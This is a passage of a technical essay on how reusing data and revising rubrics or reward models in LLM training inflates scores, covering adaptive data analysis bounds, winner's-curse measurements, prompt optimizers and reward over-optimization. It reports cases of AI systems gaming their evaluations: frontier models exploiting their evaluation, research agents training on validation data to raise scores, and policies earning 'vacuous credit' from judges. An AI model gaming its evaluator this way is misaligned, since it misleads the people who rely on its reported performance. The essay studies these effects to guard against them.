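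I would not expect a developer to do this deliberately, but each step resembles ordinary rubric revision, in which a developer proposes criteria, checks which ones track the human verdicts, adjusts the weights, and reports the agreement. The process also doesn't need a human with bad intentions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a language model searching for better programs as the adaptive analyst, and found that frontier models exploited their evaluation without adversarial framing.

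The coin-toss example is an extreme case. Real criteria overlap, so 250 of them can behave like a much smaller number of tosses. Ten rewordings of one idea, for example, count as roughly one toss. Many criteria also carry some real information, so part of the measured agreement is real, but the developer can't tell from the reused verdicts how much.

### How many questions can a data set answer?

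When k is small compared with n, the formula gives an inflation of about √(k/n)/π. It therefore takes about π²α²n worthless criteria, or roughly 10α²n, to produce an error of α. With 10,000 verdicts, 247 worthless criteria are enough to produce a 5-point error. If the developer had fixed every question in advance, they could have used the same verdicts to answer about 10²⁰ questions to within 5 points, with 95% probability.

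*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) states that when each of k questions can depend on earlier answers, sample averages are guaranteed to be accurate to within α only if the sample size n is at least about k/α². The required sample size therefore grows linearly with the number of questions. Collecting fresh data for every question would take about as much data, so in the worst case ordinary reuse saves nothing.

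Only one question in the majority-vote attack depends on earlier answers. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) groups questions into rounds, where no question depends on the answer to another in the same round. By that definition, the attack has two rounds, with 250 questions in the first and one in the second. Having few rounds therefore doesn't protect against misleading results by itself, but it does reduce the data needed for protection. With r rounds, a developer can use a fresh dataset for each, which takes about r·log k/α² samples in total. Dwork and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that needs the same amount of data and works without knowing where each round ends.

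Better general methods add random noise to each answer. This technique, borrowed from *differential privacy*, limits how much the answers can reveal about any single data point. For k questions about n data points, the noise has to be about √k/n in size, which stays small until k approaches n², hence the quadratic limit.

| Way of answering k questions to within α | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms | For k = 10,000 and α = 0.05 |
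| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averages, adaptive questions | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Fresh data for every question | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Noise, as analyzed by Bassily and colleagues | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues' method | √k/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

The last row shows a new bound that Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. It nearly matches the known lower limit for data with very many possible values, closing a gap that had been open for a decade. For a fixed data set, the bound raises the number of questions it can answer by a factor of about 1/α², or 400 when α is 0.05. The figures in the last column leave out constants and logarithmic factors that may be large, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not for planning data collection.

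Without the randomness in these methods, an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any rule, including plain averaging, into an error above 0.1 within about n log n questions, as Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* In the basic version of the attack, the analyst lists every data set consistent with the answers so far, then asks a question for which any accurate answer would rule out a constant fraction of the list. Repeating this identifies the data set, and the analyst can then ask about something on which it is unrepresentative. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic rule can still answer about n² questions accurately, assuming that pseudorandom generators exist. It does this by extracting a few random bits from the data and stretching them into noise.

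### Why n² is hard to beat

Hardt and Ullman gave the first proof of a barrier for efficient methods, at about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered it to about n², which matches what the noise-based methods achieve. Both proofs describe an analyst who works out which data points a method is holding, using only its answers. In Steinke and Ullman's version:

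1. The analyst creates a population of 2,000n items, each with its own secret key. The method receives n items drawn at random, along with their keys.
2. For each question, the analyst assigns +1 or −1 to every item and encrypts each value with that item's key. The method has to estimate the average over the population, but it can decrypt only the values of its own items.
3. The analyst keeps a running total for each item, which goes up when the item's value matches the answer and down when it does not. Accurate answers have to track the values in the sample, so the totals of the sampled items drift upward. The other totals have no such drift.
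4. When an item's total crosses a threshold, the analyst treats it as part of the sample and sets its value to zero in later questions. This leaves the method with fewer and fewer useful items, until it can no longer answer accurately.

The assigned values come from a *fingerprinting code*, a tool for tracing pirated films. A distributor puts different hidden marks in each customer's copy and can identify the culprits from the marks in an illegal copy, even when several customers have mixed their copies. Hardt and Ullman recover the sample one item at a time, using about n² questions for each item. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that keeps tracing as the questions continue, so about n² questions are enough for the whole sample. Their result holds even if the method only has to give slightly informative answers to a little more than half of the questions.

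The proofs assume that the method runs in a reasonable time, that secure encryption exists, and that the analyst chooses the population and so knows all about it. They also assume that the number of possible data points grows faster than any power of n, which is easily true of free-text prompts.

That last assumption is odd, because an analyst who already knew the population would have little reason to ask questions about a sample. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) raised this objection in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* and tested whether the barrier depends on the assumption. They split the adversary into a sampler that creates the population and an analyst that learns nothing from the sampler. About n² questions still defeat every efficient method. The analyst uses its first few questions to read out a public key stored in every data point, then uses that key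 to encrypt values for items whose secret keys it has never seen. This result needs a stronger assumption, that public-key cryptography is possible. They also showed that attacks built like the known ones can't defeat a method with unlimited computing power in this setting. Whether another kind of attack could is still an open question.

The n² barrier limits what anyone can guarantee for every possible sequence of questions, but it doesn't predict when a real training loop will go wrong. It relies on encrypted messages, which no developer sends when revising a rubric. I think the linear limit matters more in practice, because the majority vote needs no encryption and no knowledge of the population, though that limit is still a worst case. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts, even though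 the proposer in a self-improvement loop adapts its candidates to earlier results on the same data.

### Which data in a training loop are exposed?

All these counts apply to one data set at a time, and a training run uses several, which wear out at different rates.

During the first pass through the training data, each prompt is new to the policy. From the second pass on, the policy has already been updated on its earlier scores for that prompt. In some systems, the evaluator also depends on earlier results. Wu and colleagues' system revises each prompt's rubric every time the prompt is reused, so the second score uses criteria written in response to the first. The system also keeps an anchor rubric that the reviser cannot edit, so that part of the evaluator stays fixed while the policy adapts.

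*Autorubric* (2026) reports a typical arrangement, in which a training run made five passes over 321 prompts and scored the policy on 81 validation prompts every five steps. The reported result was the best of the ten checkpoints scored, step 25, at 0.795. By step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629. If the validation scores had no influence on training, the ten checkpoints count as questions fixed in advance, and the only bias is the *winner's curse*, meaning that a candidate chosen for scoring best was probably lucky as well as good. The error bound for ten fixed questions on 81 prompts is 0.19, which is larger than that fall. The actual error is probably much smaller, but 81 prompts can guarantee little. *Autorubric* describes these repeated measurements as descriptive and not as independent confirmation.

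If someone had used those scores to adjust the rubric and restart training, the later checkpoints would have been adaptive queries. Validation data can also influence a later round through feedback other than scores. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) gives the examples of passing a few failed cases, or a summary of common error types, to whatever writes the next candidate, and notes that different kinds of feedback may cause different amounts of bias.

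The amount of text passed back to the reviser gives a rough idea of how much reuse can mislead. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if everything learned so far fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b versions of the next question, and the union bound can cover them all. With 1,000 prompts and b = 100, the error bound is already 19 percentage points, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of plain text. The bound is therefore far too loose to be useful for a reviser that reads whole outputs.

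A revision made after reading individual outputs can still generalize. "Answers often leave out the dosage" is probably as true of fresh prompts as of the ones the reviser read. A revision overfits when its criteria fit peculiarities of the particular prompts, and someone reading the data can find these much faster than someone who sees only averages. In stress tests, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave research agents access to individual validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance. The agents found strategies specific to the validation set, and these did not reproduce without access to it.

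Human verdicts are probably the most exposed data, because they are expensive and developers reuse the same ones to write criteria, set weights, choose a judge and report agreement. Each verdict also belongs to a particular output, so reusing the verdicts means reusing the outputs too. Han and Kim avoided this problem by sealing their evaluation labels until the rubrics were final.

Training usually draws new outputs from the policy at each step, which removes part of the sampling error. Suppose a policy passes half the time overall. If it passes every prompt x with probability φ_t(x) = 0.5, the choice of prompts makes no difference, and all the noise comes from outputs that won't be scored again. If it always passes half of the prompts and always fails the others, all the noise comes from the choice of prompts, and reusing them preserves it. Real policies fall between these extremes, and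 scoring several outputs per prompt shows how much of the noise comes from the prompts.

An exception is a system that revises the evaluator and applies it within a single step, as OnlineRubrics does. That step's outputs are not fresh with respect to the new criteria, even if the prompt has never appeared before, but the next step's outputs are.

### When the prompts are new every time

Some developers have a practically unlimited supply of prompts. WeChat Search, for example, could give each training step prompts that had never influenced the policy or the evaluator. On such prompts, φ_t does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again and Ŝ(r_t, π_t) is an unbiased estimate of S(r_t, π_t), with no inflation, regardless of how many rounds of revision came before.

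The standard still changes, and evaluator errors are still exploited. In two domains, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that independent scores on prompts outside the training distribution rose and then fell, while the score under the training rubric kept rising.

Fresh prompts don't fix an evaluator fitted to reused verdicts, either. Suppose the developer adopts the coin-toss rubric because 65.5% agreement looks good, and trains on new prompts at every step. The score will accurately estimate how well the policy satisfies that rubric, and it can rise a long way as the policy learns to produce answers with an even number of words. But the rubric matched the 1,000 verdicts by chance, and scoring new prompts with the same rubric can't reveal that, however many are used.

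## How much overfitting from reuse has been measured?

Combining coin-toss criteria by majority vote is close to the worst thing a developer can do with a reused set. Researchers measure the inflation from ordinary reuse by scoring the same system twice, once on the data that guided the search and once on a large set that played no part in it. The published differences range from almost zero to 26 percentage points.

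### Loops that keep whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured inflation in a simple loop where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on the same selection set of n items every generation and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction.

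The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). All three have known correct answers, so accuracy on new items measures the intended quality directly. Hu and Tang set aside 600 items per task to measure this accuracy. They wrote down their design and hypotheses before the main runs, and took the failed questions from a separate pool so that n would affect only the scoring. Each result below averages eight runs with small Qwen2.5 models.

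| Task and model size | Inflation, n = 16 | Inflation, n = 64 | Inflation, n = 256 | Real gain, n = 16 | Real gain, n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With a selection set of 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Each item in a 16-item set is worth 6.25 points, so the 13-to-20-point difference amounts to about two or three lucky answers.

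The loop's score can be inflated whether or not real accuracy improves. On TREC, the models improved by about 14 points even with 16 items, though the loop's score overstated the gain. On Banking77, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points with 16 items, but real accuracy did not improve. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

These figures are well below the worst case. Each run scored about 80 rewrites. For 80 worthless criteria, the majority-vote formula gives an inflation of about 46 points on 16 verdicts and 17 points on 256.

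### The winner's curse in a single choice

Hu and Tang also give a formula for how much one choice overstates the winner. Suppose K candidates compete on n fresh items. On average, the best-scoring candidate's measured gain over the current instruction exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K

- σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores around their group's average. Its square is s² + u/n, where s is the standard deviation of their true accuracies and u is the per-item variance of the noise that is independent between candidates.
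- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences.
- κ_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.

The winner's measured score exceeds the group's mean by σ·κ_K on average, but only a fraction h² of that lead remains on new items. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

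The formula does not include noise that all the candidates share. For example, if the current instruction happens to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better by the same amount. That doesn't affect which candidate wins, and on fresh items it averages to zero.

Suppose four candidates have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, so s = 0.02. Suppose also that the per-item difference in score between a candidate and the current instruction has a variance of 0.1, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, and that half of that variance is independent between candidates, so u = 0.05. With n = 16, σ² = 0.0004 + 0.05/16 ≈ 0.0035, so σ ≈ 0.059 and h² ≈ 0.11. The overstatement is then 0.89 × 0.059 × 1.03 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points.

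| Items (n) | Winner's measured lead over its group | Real lead | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The independent noise is as large as the true differences when n = u/s², which is 125 items here. With fewer items, most of the winner's lead comes from this noise.

The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop adopts it. Adoption selects for luck a second time, because the loop takes only candidates that appear to beat the current instruction. A single rewrite that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases its score overstates its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average. This matters because most rewrites were harmful. After the first generation, only 4 to 39%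 improved on the current instruction, depending on the task and model.

When the model accounted for adoption, its predictions for changes adopted in the first generation were close on average. With 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. The figures were 3.8 and 3.2 with 64 items, and 1.3 and 0.1 with 256. The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, for instance, the model predicted 7.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 12.9.

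The theory stops applying once the loop has adopted an instruction partly by luck and keeps using the same items. With 16 items, later changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with about 9.7 points for a choice made on fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest that the overstatement is smaller because luck has already inflated the current instruction's score, which makes it harder for new instructions to beat. Inflation therefore builds up over a run, but more slowly than it would if the separate winner's curses simply added together.

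The handicap from reusing a selection set may even be useful. In a small exploratory test on TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every generation. The loop adopted twice as many changes as it did with the reused set, but its real gain was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Each new set gives harmful rewrites another chance to look good. The test had only three runs per condition, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

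### Prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang tested two ready-made programs that developers use to search for prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2, with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. GEPA rewrites an instruction after reviewing failures on training examples, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them using validation scores.

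| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, n = 16 | Real gain, n = 16 | Reported gain, n = 256 | Real gain, n = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, the scores that the optimizers use internally overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. GEPA's developers reported their results on separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on those results.

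The GEPA columns differ in the number of candidates as well as in validation set size. The comparison fixed the total number of scored answers, and a smaller set uses fewer of them per candidate, so GEPA collected 91 candidate programs with 16 items and only 9 with 256. Scores from the smaller set were noisier, and GEPA used them to choose among far more candidates. The extra search may explain why GEPA's real gains were no worse with 16 items. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same pool with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

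The overstatement is most misleading when little real improvement is left to find. When GEPA was run again with 16 items on a program it had already optimized, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When Hu and Tang's own loop started from a competent instruction, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Late in a project, when the easy gains are gone, most of the improvement measured on a small set is likely to be noise.

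### Large validation sets

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* used much larger validation sets, most with 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and found little overfitting. In each of up to several hundred rounds, an AI research agent (Claude Opus) edited training code, trained a model and received its validation score. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a language model. In another task, the agent had to build a reward model from human comparisons of answers, so it was searching for a better evaluator.

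On all eight tasks, validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. In a second version, the agent saw only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. It did at least as well as before on every task, and on the five classification tasks the gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points.

The proposed explanation is that good strategies can be described briefly. To test this, one agent summarized each strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments), and a fresh agent with no access to the validation set tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Without a summary, it only matched the first agent's opening attempt. One strategy for training a language model still worked when summarized in 16 tokens but failed at 8. Such a short summary can't hold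 much information about individual validation examples, so an improvement that can be reproduced from it is probably real.

The results were very different in the stress test mentioned earlier, where agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize their score. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was better than the held-out result by more than a relative 10%. The agents had simply trained on the validation data. None of the 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token summary. Neither could the results at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failure to reproduce is a good warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

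It is hard to say which change caused the damage, because the instructions and the access changed together. Five of the eight tasks also had smaller validation sets (only 200 images in one case), and two of those five had deliberately wrong labels. On the reward-modeling task, however, the validation set stayed at 5,000 comparisons and the agent still trained on it, so a large set does not protect against a searcher that can copy its contents into the model.

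### One choice from a finished shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a milder kind of reuse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used one set of questions to search for a shortlist of prompts, then scored the whole shortlist on a separate set and reported the best score. Across 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget, that score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, depending on the subject and search method.

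Most of that gap is probably not a winner's curse. The reference is the expected score of a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, with better prompts more likely to be drawn. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that scores 5 points higher is only about 5% more likely to be drawn, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, which the best prompt ought to beat anyway. When they compared the winner's score with what the same way of choosing would achieve on fresh data, the average error was only 0.22 points. Their correction method, SIREN, had an error of 0.24 points against its own target.

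The small error makes sense because the search did not use the questions on which the final choice was based. The simulations also show that the bias grows with the number of candidates compared.

### Tuning the grader

Most of these experiments kept the scoring rule fixed and changed the system it scored. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) instead changed the grading prompt and kept the outputs and the experts' grades the same. They tested five judge models on school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests.

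One method used MIPROv2 to rewrite the grading prompt so that the judge made smaller errors on synthetic examples. A language model had written these examples to match target grades, and a second model had checked them. On the real outputs, the plain rubric was more accurate than the optimized prompt in 19 of 20 combinations of judge and data set. The optimized prompt raised the average error from 11.9% to 33.3% of the scoring scale with GPT-4o on essays, and from 9.8% to 46.9% with GPT-4.1 on harmful requests. Many of the other differences were tiny.

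Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimized prompts overfitted the synthetic data. That is plausible, but they did not report the error on the synthetic examples alongside the error on new ones, so the study gives no figure for inflation. There are two other possible explanations:

- The synthetic examples may have been unlike the real outputs. A prompt could then work perfectly on any number of new synthetic examples and still fail on real ones, which is a problem of using the wrong population and not of reusing data.
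- Some prompts may simply have broken. On the DNA records, four different judges had exactly the same average error after optimization, and their comparisons with the baseline had the same standard error. Different models would rarely agree so closely unless the prompt led them to give the same grades.

Another method split each rubric into smaller criteria and tuned their weights on 85 synthetic examples. It did worse than the plain rubric for all five judges on both data sets where the team tried it. Splitting the rubric, rather than tuning the weights, may have caused this. Neither kind of automatic tuning reliably beat the rubric the experts used.

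### Why public benchmarks held up

Machine learning researchers worried about reused test sets long before language models wrote prompts, but two studies from 2019, both summarized in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, eased the concern. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. If models had overfit to the old images, their improvements would have vanished on the new ones, so the drop probably had another cause. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

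The evidence is less reassuring for automatic tuning of training settings. A large 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting to validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings were worse than the defaults.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the mild results, and some apply to rubrics better than others. Mania and colleagues point out that competing models make mostly the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may be equivalent to far fewer distinct ones. The same may be true of overlapping criteria. Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, but a pass-or-fail criterion has only two. Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts who give most weight to recent results or stay close to their starting point, and who therefore adapt less than a worst-case adversary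 would. Human revisers may well behave like this. The argument that short descriptions limit overfitting applies to a general criterion such as "states the dosage", but less well to a long rubric written for one prompt.

### Where a rubric reviser fits in

The size of the reused set explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In the worked example, the overstatement falls to 0.05 points with 5,000 items. Hu and Tang's formula therefore implies that the winner's curse would be hard to detect with validation sets as large as the research agents had.

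Whether the searcher sees examples from the selection set seems to matter less than how it uses them. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the failed questions shown to the model came from the selection set itself. Late in those runs, inflation (after subtracting the starting instruction's luck) averaged 16.5 points with 16 items and 7.3 with 64. In the main runs, where the failed questions came from other data, the averages were 13.6 and 7.2. The margins of error overlap, and the runs also differed in other ways. The model had little opportunity to memorize the examples, because it was prompted for instructions of at most 120 words that would help "in general (not only on these examples)". The agents in the stress test had the opposite instructions and no word limit.

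A reviser who reads whole outputs has much of the access that the stress-test agents had, but usually works with sets closer in size to Hu and Tang's, such as the 100 outputs in the EvalGen study. A reviser normally doesn't overfit as badly as those agents did because its goal is to describe good answers rather than to raise a score on particular data. That protection weakens if someone repeatedly trains or selects the reviser for agreement with the same verdicts.

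Hu and Tang's results for 64 and 256 items suggest that a reviser with about 100 verdicts and no incentive to memorize them would inflate scores by between 1 and 12 points. This is a rough guess because their loops chose among instructions for tasks with fixed right answers, so the standard could not change and there was no judge to exploit. Most of the other experiments also varied prompts or models under a fixed metric, and none revised a reward while training a policy on it.

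## Does revising the reward stop the policy from exploiting it?

Held-out prompts remove inflation but not the evaluator errors that the policy exploits. Developers usually find outputs that the evaluator wrongly credits, fix the criterion or retrain the reward model, and continue training. In published experiments, this often produces a better policy than training on a fixed evaluator. Fewer experiments measured exploitation itself, and in the most careful of these it fell but did not disappear.

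### Over-optimization

When a policy trains for long enough against an imperfect evaluator, the evaluator's score keeps rising while independently judged quality levels off or falls. This is called *over-optimization*, and it counts as exploited evaluator error when the reported gain is split into its parts. The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model, the gold model, stands in for people. It labels pairs of outputs, a smaller proxy model learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the proxy. Both models then score the same policy outputs on held-out prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts can't explain why the proxy score rises while the gold score falls.

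Fan and Yoon found a similar pattern with a fixed rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. A panel of three stronger models scored the policy on separate test conversations, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's score declined. This alone doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the judge, because the panel scored different prompts under different instructions, and its score would also fall if the three models began to disagree more often.

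A deletion test gives more direct evidence. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 outputs that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the relevant criterion required, leaving only general remarks. Of the outputs each judge had credited when intact, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In a control where GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks and left the required content, the judges still credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

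Fan and Yoon call credit for missing content *vacuous credit*. The figures show that the judge would usually have given the same credit without the required content, so including it adds little to the policy's reward. They don't show that 82% of the original awards were undeserved, since many of the intact outputs may have contained that content. If one answer asks the patient a required question and another only mentions the subject, both can get credit for the criterion. The second may then score higher on another criterion, in which case GRPO will push the policy towards it.

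### Retraining on the policy's latest outputs

A reward model learns from outputs that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its outputs become less like those examples, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and train the reward model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this by running the gold-model experiment for four rounds. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

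They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating this kind of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each round had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new proxy learned from these comparisons.
3. A policy trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps.

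Every 300 steps, both models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that neither the policy nor the proxy had trained on. Wolf and colleagues repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

They also varied what carried over between rounds. A new proxy could learn from only the latest comparisons, from all of them, or from a mixture the same size as one round's data. The reward could come from the latest proxy or from a combination of all proxies so far. The policy could restart from its original version, continue from the last round, or start from a point between the two.

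Wolf and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities of two policies. In the first round, the gold score collapsed at large distances, falling below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at these distances however they combined the comparisons, provided that the policy restarted from its original version each time. The gap between the proxy's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round.

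Training each proxy on the comparisons from every round so far worked best. By the fourth round, the proxy had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces over-optimization. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so fresh outputs helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

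For most methods, the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every design. In each round, the two models' score distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. Wolf and colleagues also explain why more rounds might not lead to a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of the policy it produced. One known set of conditions guarantees convergence to such a model, but it requires that a small change in the reward model change the outputs only slightly, and policy training generally violates this requirement.

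A policy that had already learned to exploit a proxy was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. This matters for rubric revision because developers often edit a rubric mid-run and resume from the same policy, which keeps whatever it learned from the old rubric.

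The models were tiny compared with current ones, and the gold model applied a fixed standard consistently. Human labels would be noisier, and a policy could learn to fool the people giving them. Each round also added 1,000 new labels from the gold model, which defined success in the first place. A language model that rewrites a rubric after reading outputs gets no such new information, so these results may not carry over to it.

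### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, which turns differences between pairs of outputs into new criteria, gained up to 8 points over training on fixed human-written rubrics. The table shows results for the variant that compares the policy's outputs with those of its version from the previous step. It also includes a baseline that Rezaei and colleagues tested, in which the extractor reads one output at a time.

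| Measure | Untrained model | Fixed human rubrics | Criteria from single outputs | OnlineRubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA accuracy (science) | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy (math) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
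| Score on held-out expert rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |

In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares two models' answers to general requests. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, falls to 2.4 when adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. Training on the fixed rubrics raised the unadjusted win rate by 16 points but barely changed the adjusted one. Much of the unadjusted gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. On GPQA and GSM8K, whose questions have known answers, the gains are 1.9 and 0.6 points.

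The method that reads single outputs raised the score on held-out expert rubrics above what the fixed rubrics achieved, but accuracy on both GPQA and GSM8K fell below that of the untrained model. The drops are small and could be chance, but over-optimization would produce the same pattern. The rubric score alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the revision worked.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* presents RACE, which trains one model alternately as the policy and as the writer of its rubrics. RACE switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups of outputs receive nearly identical high scores. It averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with checkable answers, compared with 71.3 for the best method that alternated on a fixed schedule and 71.1 for the best method with fixed rubrics. The RACE figure comes from three runs, while the figures for the other methods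 come from earlier reports.

It would be a mistake to conclude that RACE fixes errors in its rubrics. When a rubric barely separates a group of varied outputs, RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, y⁺ and y⁻, with the margin m_old between their scores. A new rubric that separates the same pair by m_new earns

reward = m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range −1 to 1

The new rubric therefore gets a higher reward when it further separates the pair in the order the old rubric gave. If y⁺ ranked first because it exploited the old rubric, the reward favors new rubrics that widen its lead.

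The benchmark improvement probably comes from giving the policy a clearer training signal. Revising the rubrics did not produce the gain by itself, since a variant that still revised them but no longer skipped uninformative groups averaged 70.8, slightly below the best method with fixed rubrics.

The same experiments show that an evaluator can rank existing outputs well and still be a poor target for training. On RewardBench2, which tests whether an evaluator prefers the better answer, an ordinary reward model scored 86.4 and RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. Yet the policy trained on that reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of any method. Over-optimization is one possible reason, though the paper did not test for it.

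### Rewriting criteria without changing the requirement

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric restricts the reviser more tightly. At the end of each training stage, a model may reword an ambiguous criterion but not change what the initial rubric requires. The rewording takes effect only if it raises agreement with a reference panel by more than 2 percentage points on 20 held-out cases and passes a separate review of its meaning. The model that proposes the rewording has no access to the held-out outputs or the panel's verdicts on them.

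A rewording can pass this check by chance. If each of the 20 cases contributes one verdict, a single changed verdict moves agreement by 5 points, so a rewording passes if it gains agreement on just one more case than it loses. If it changes four verdicts, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower agreement, it passes with probability 5/16, or 31%. The reference panel also runs on GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that judges the outputs during training and proposes the rewordings, so the check measures agreement between two uses of one model, not agreement with people.

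MetaRubric changes several other things at the same time:

- It shifts weight, by up to about a fifth, towards groups of criteria that the policy fails more often.
- It scores separately whether an output meets a criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three.
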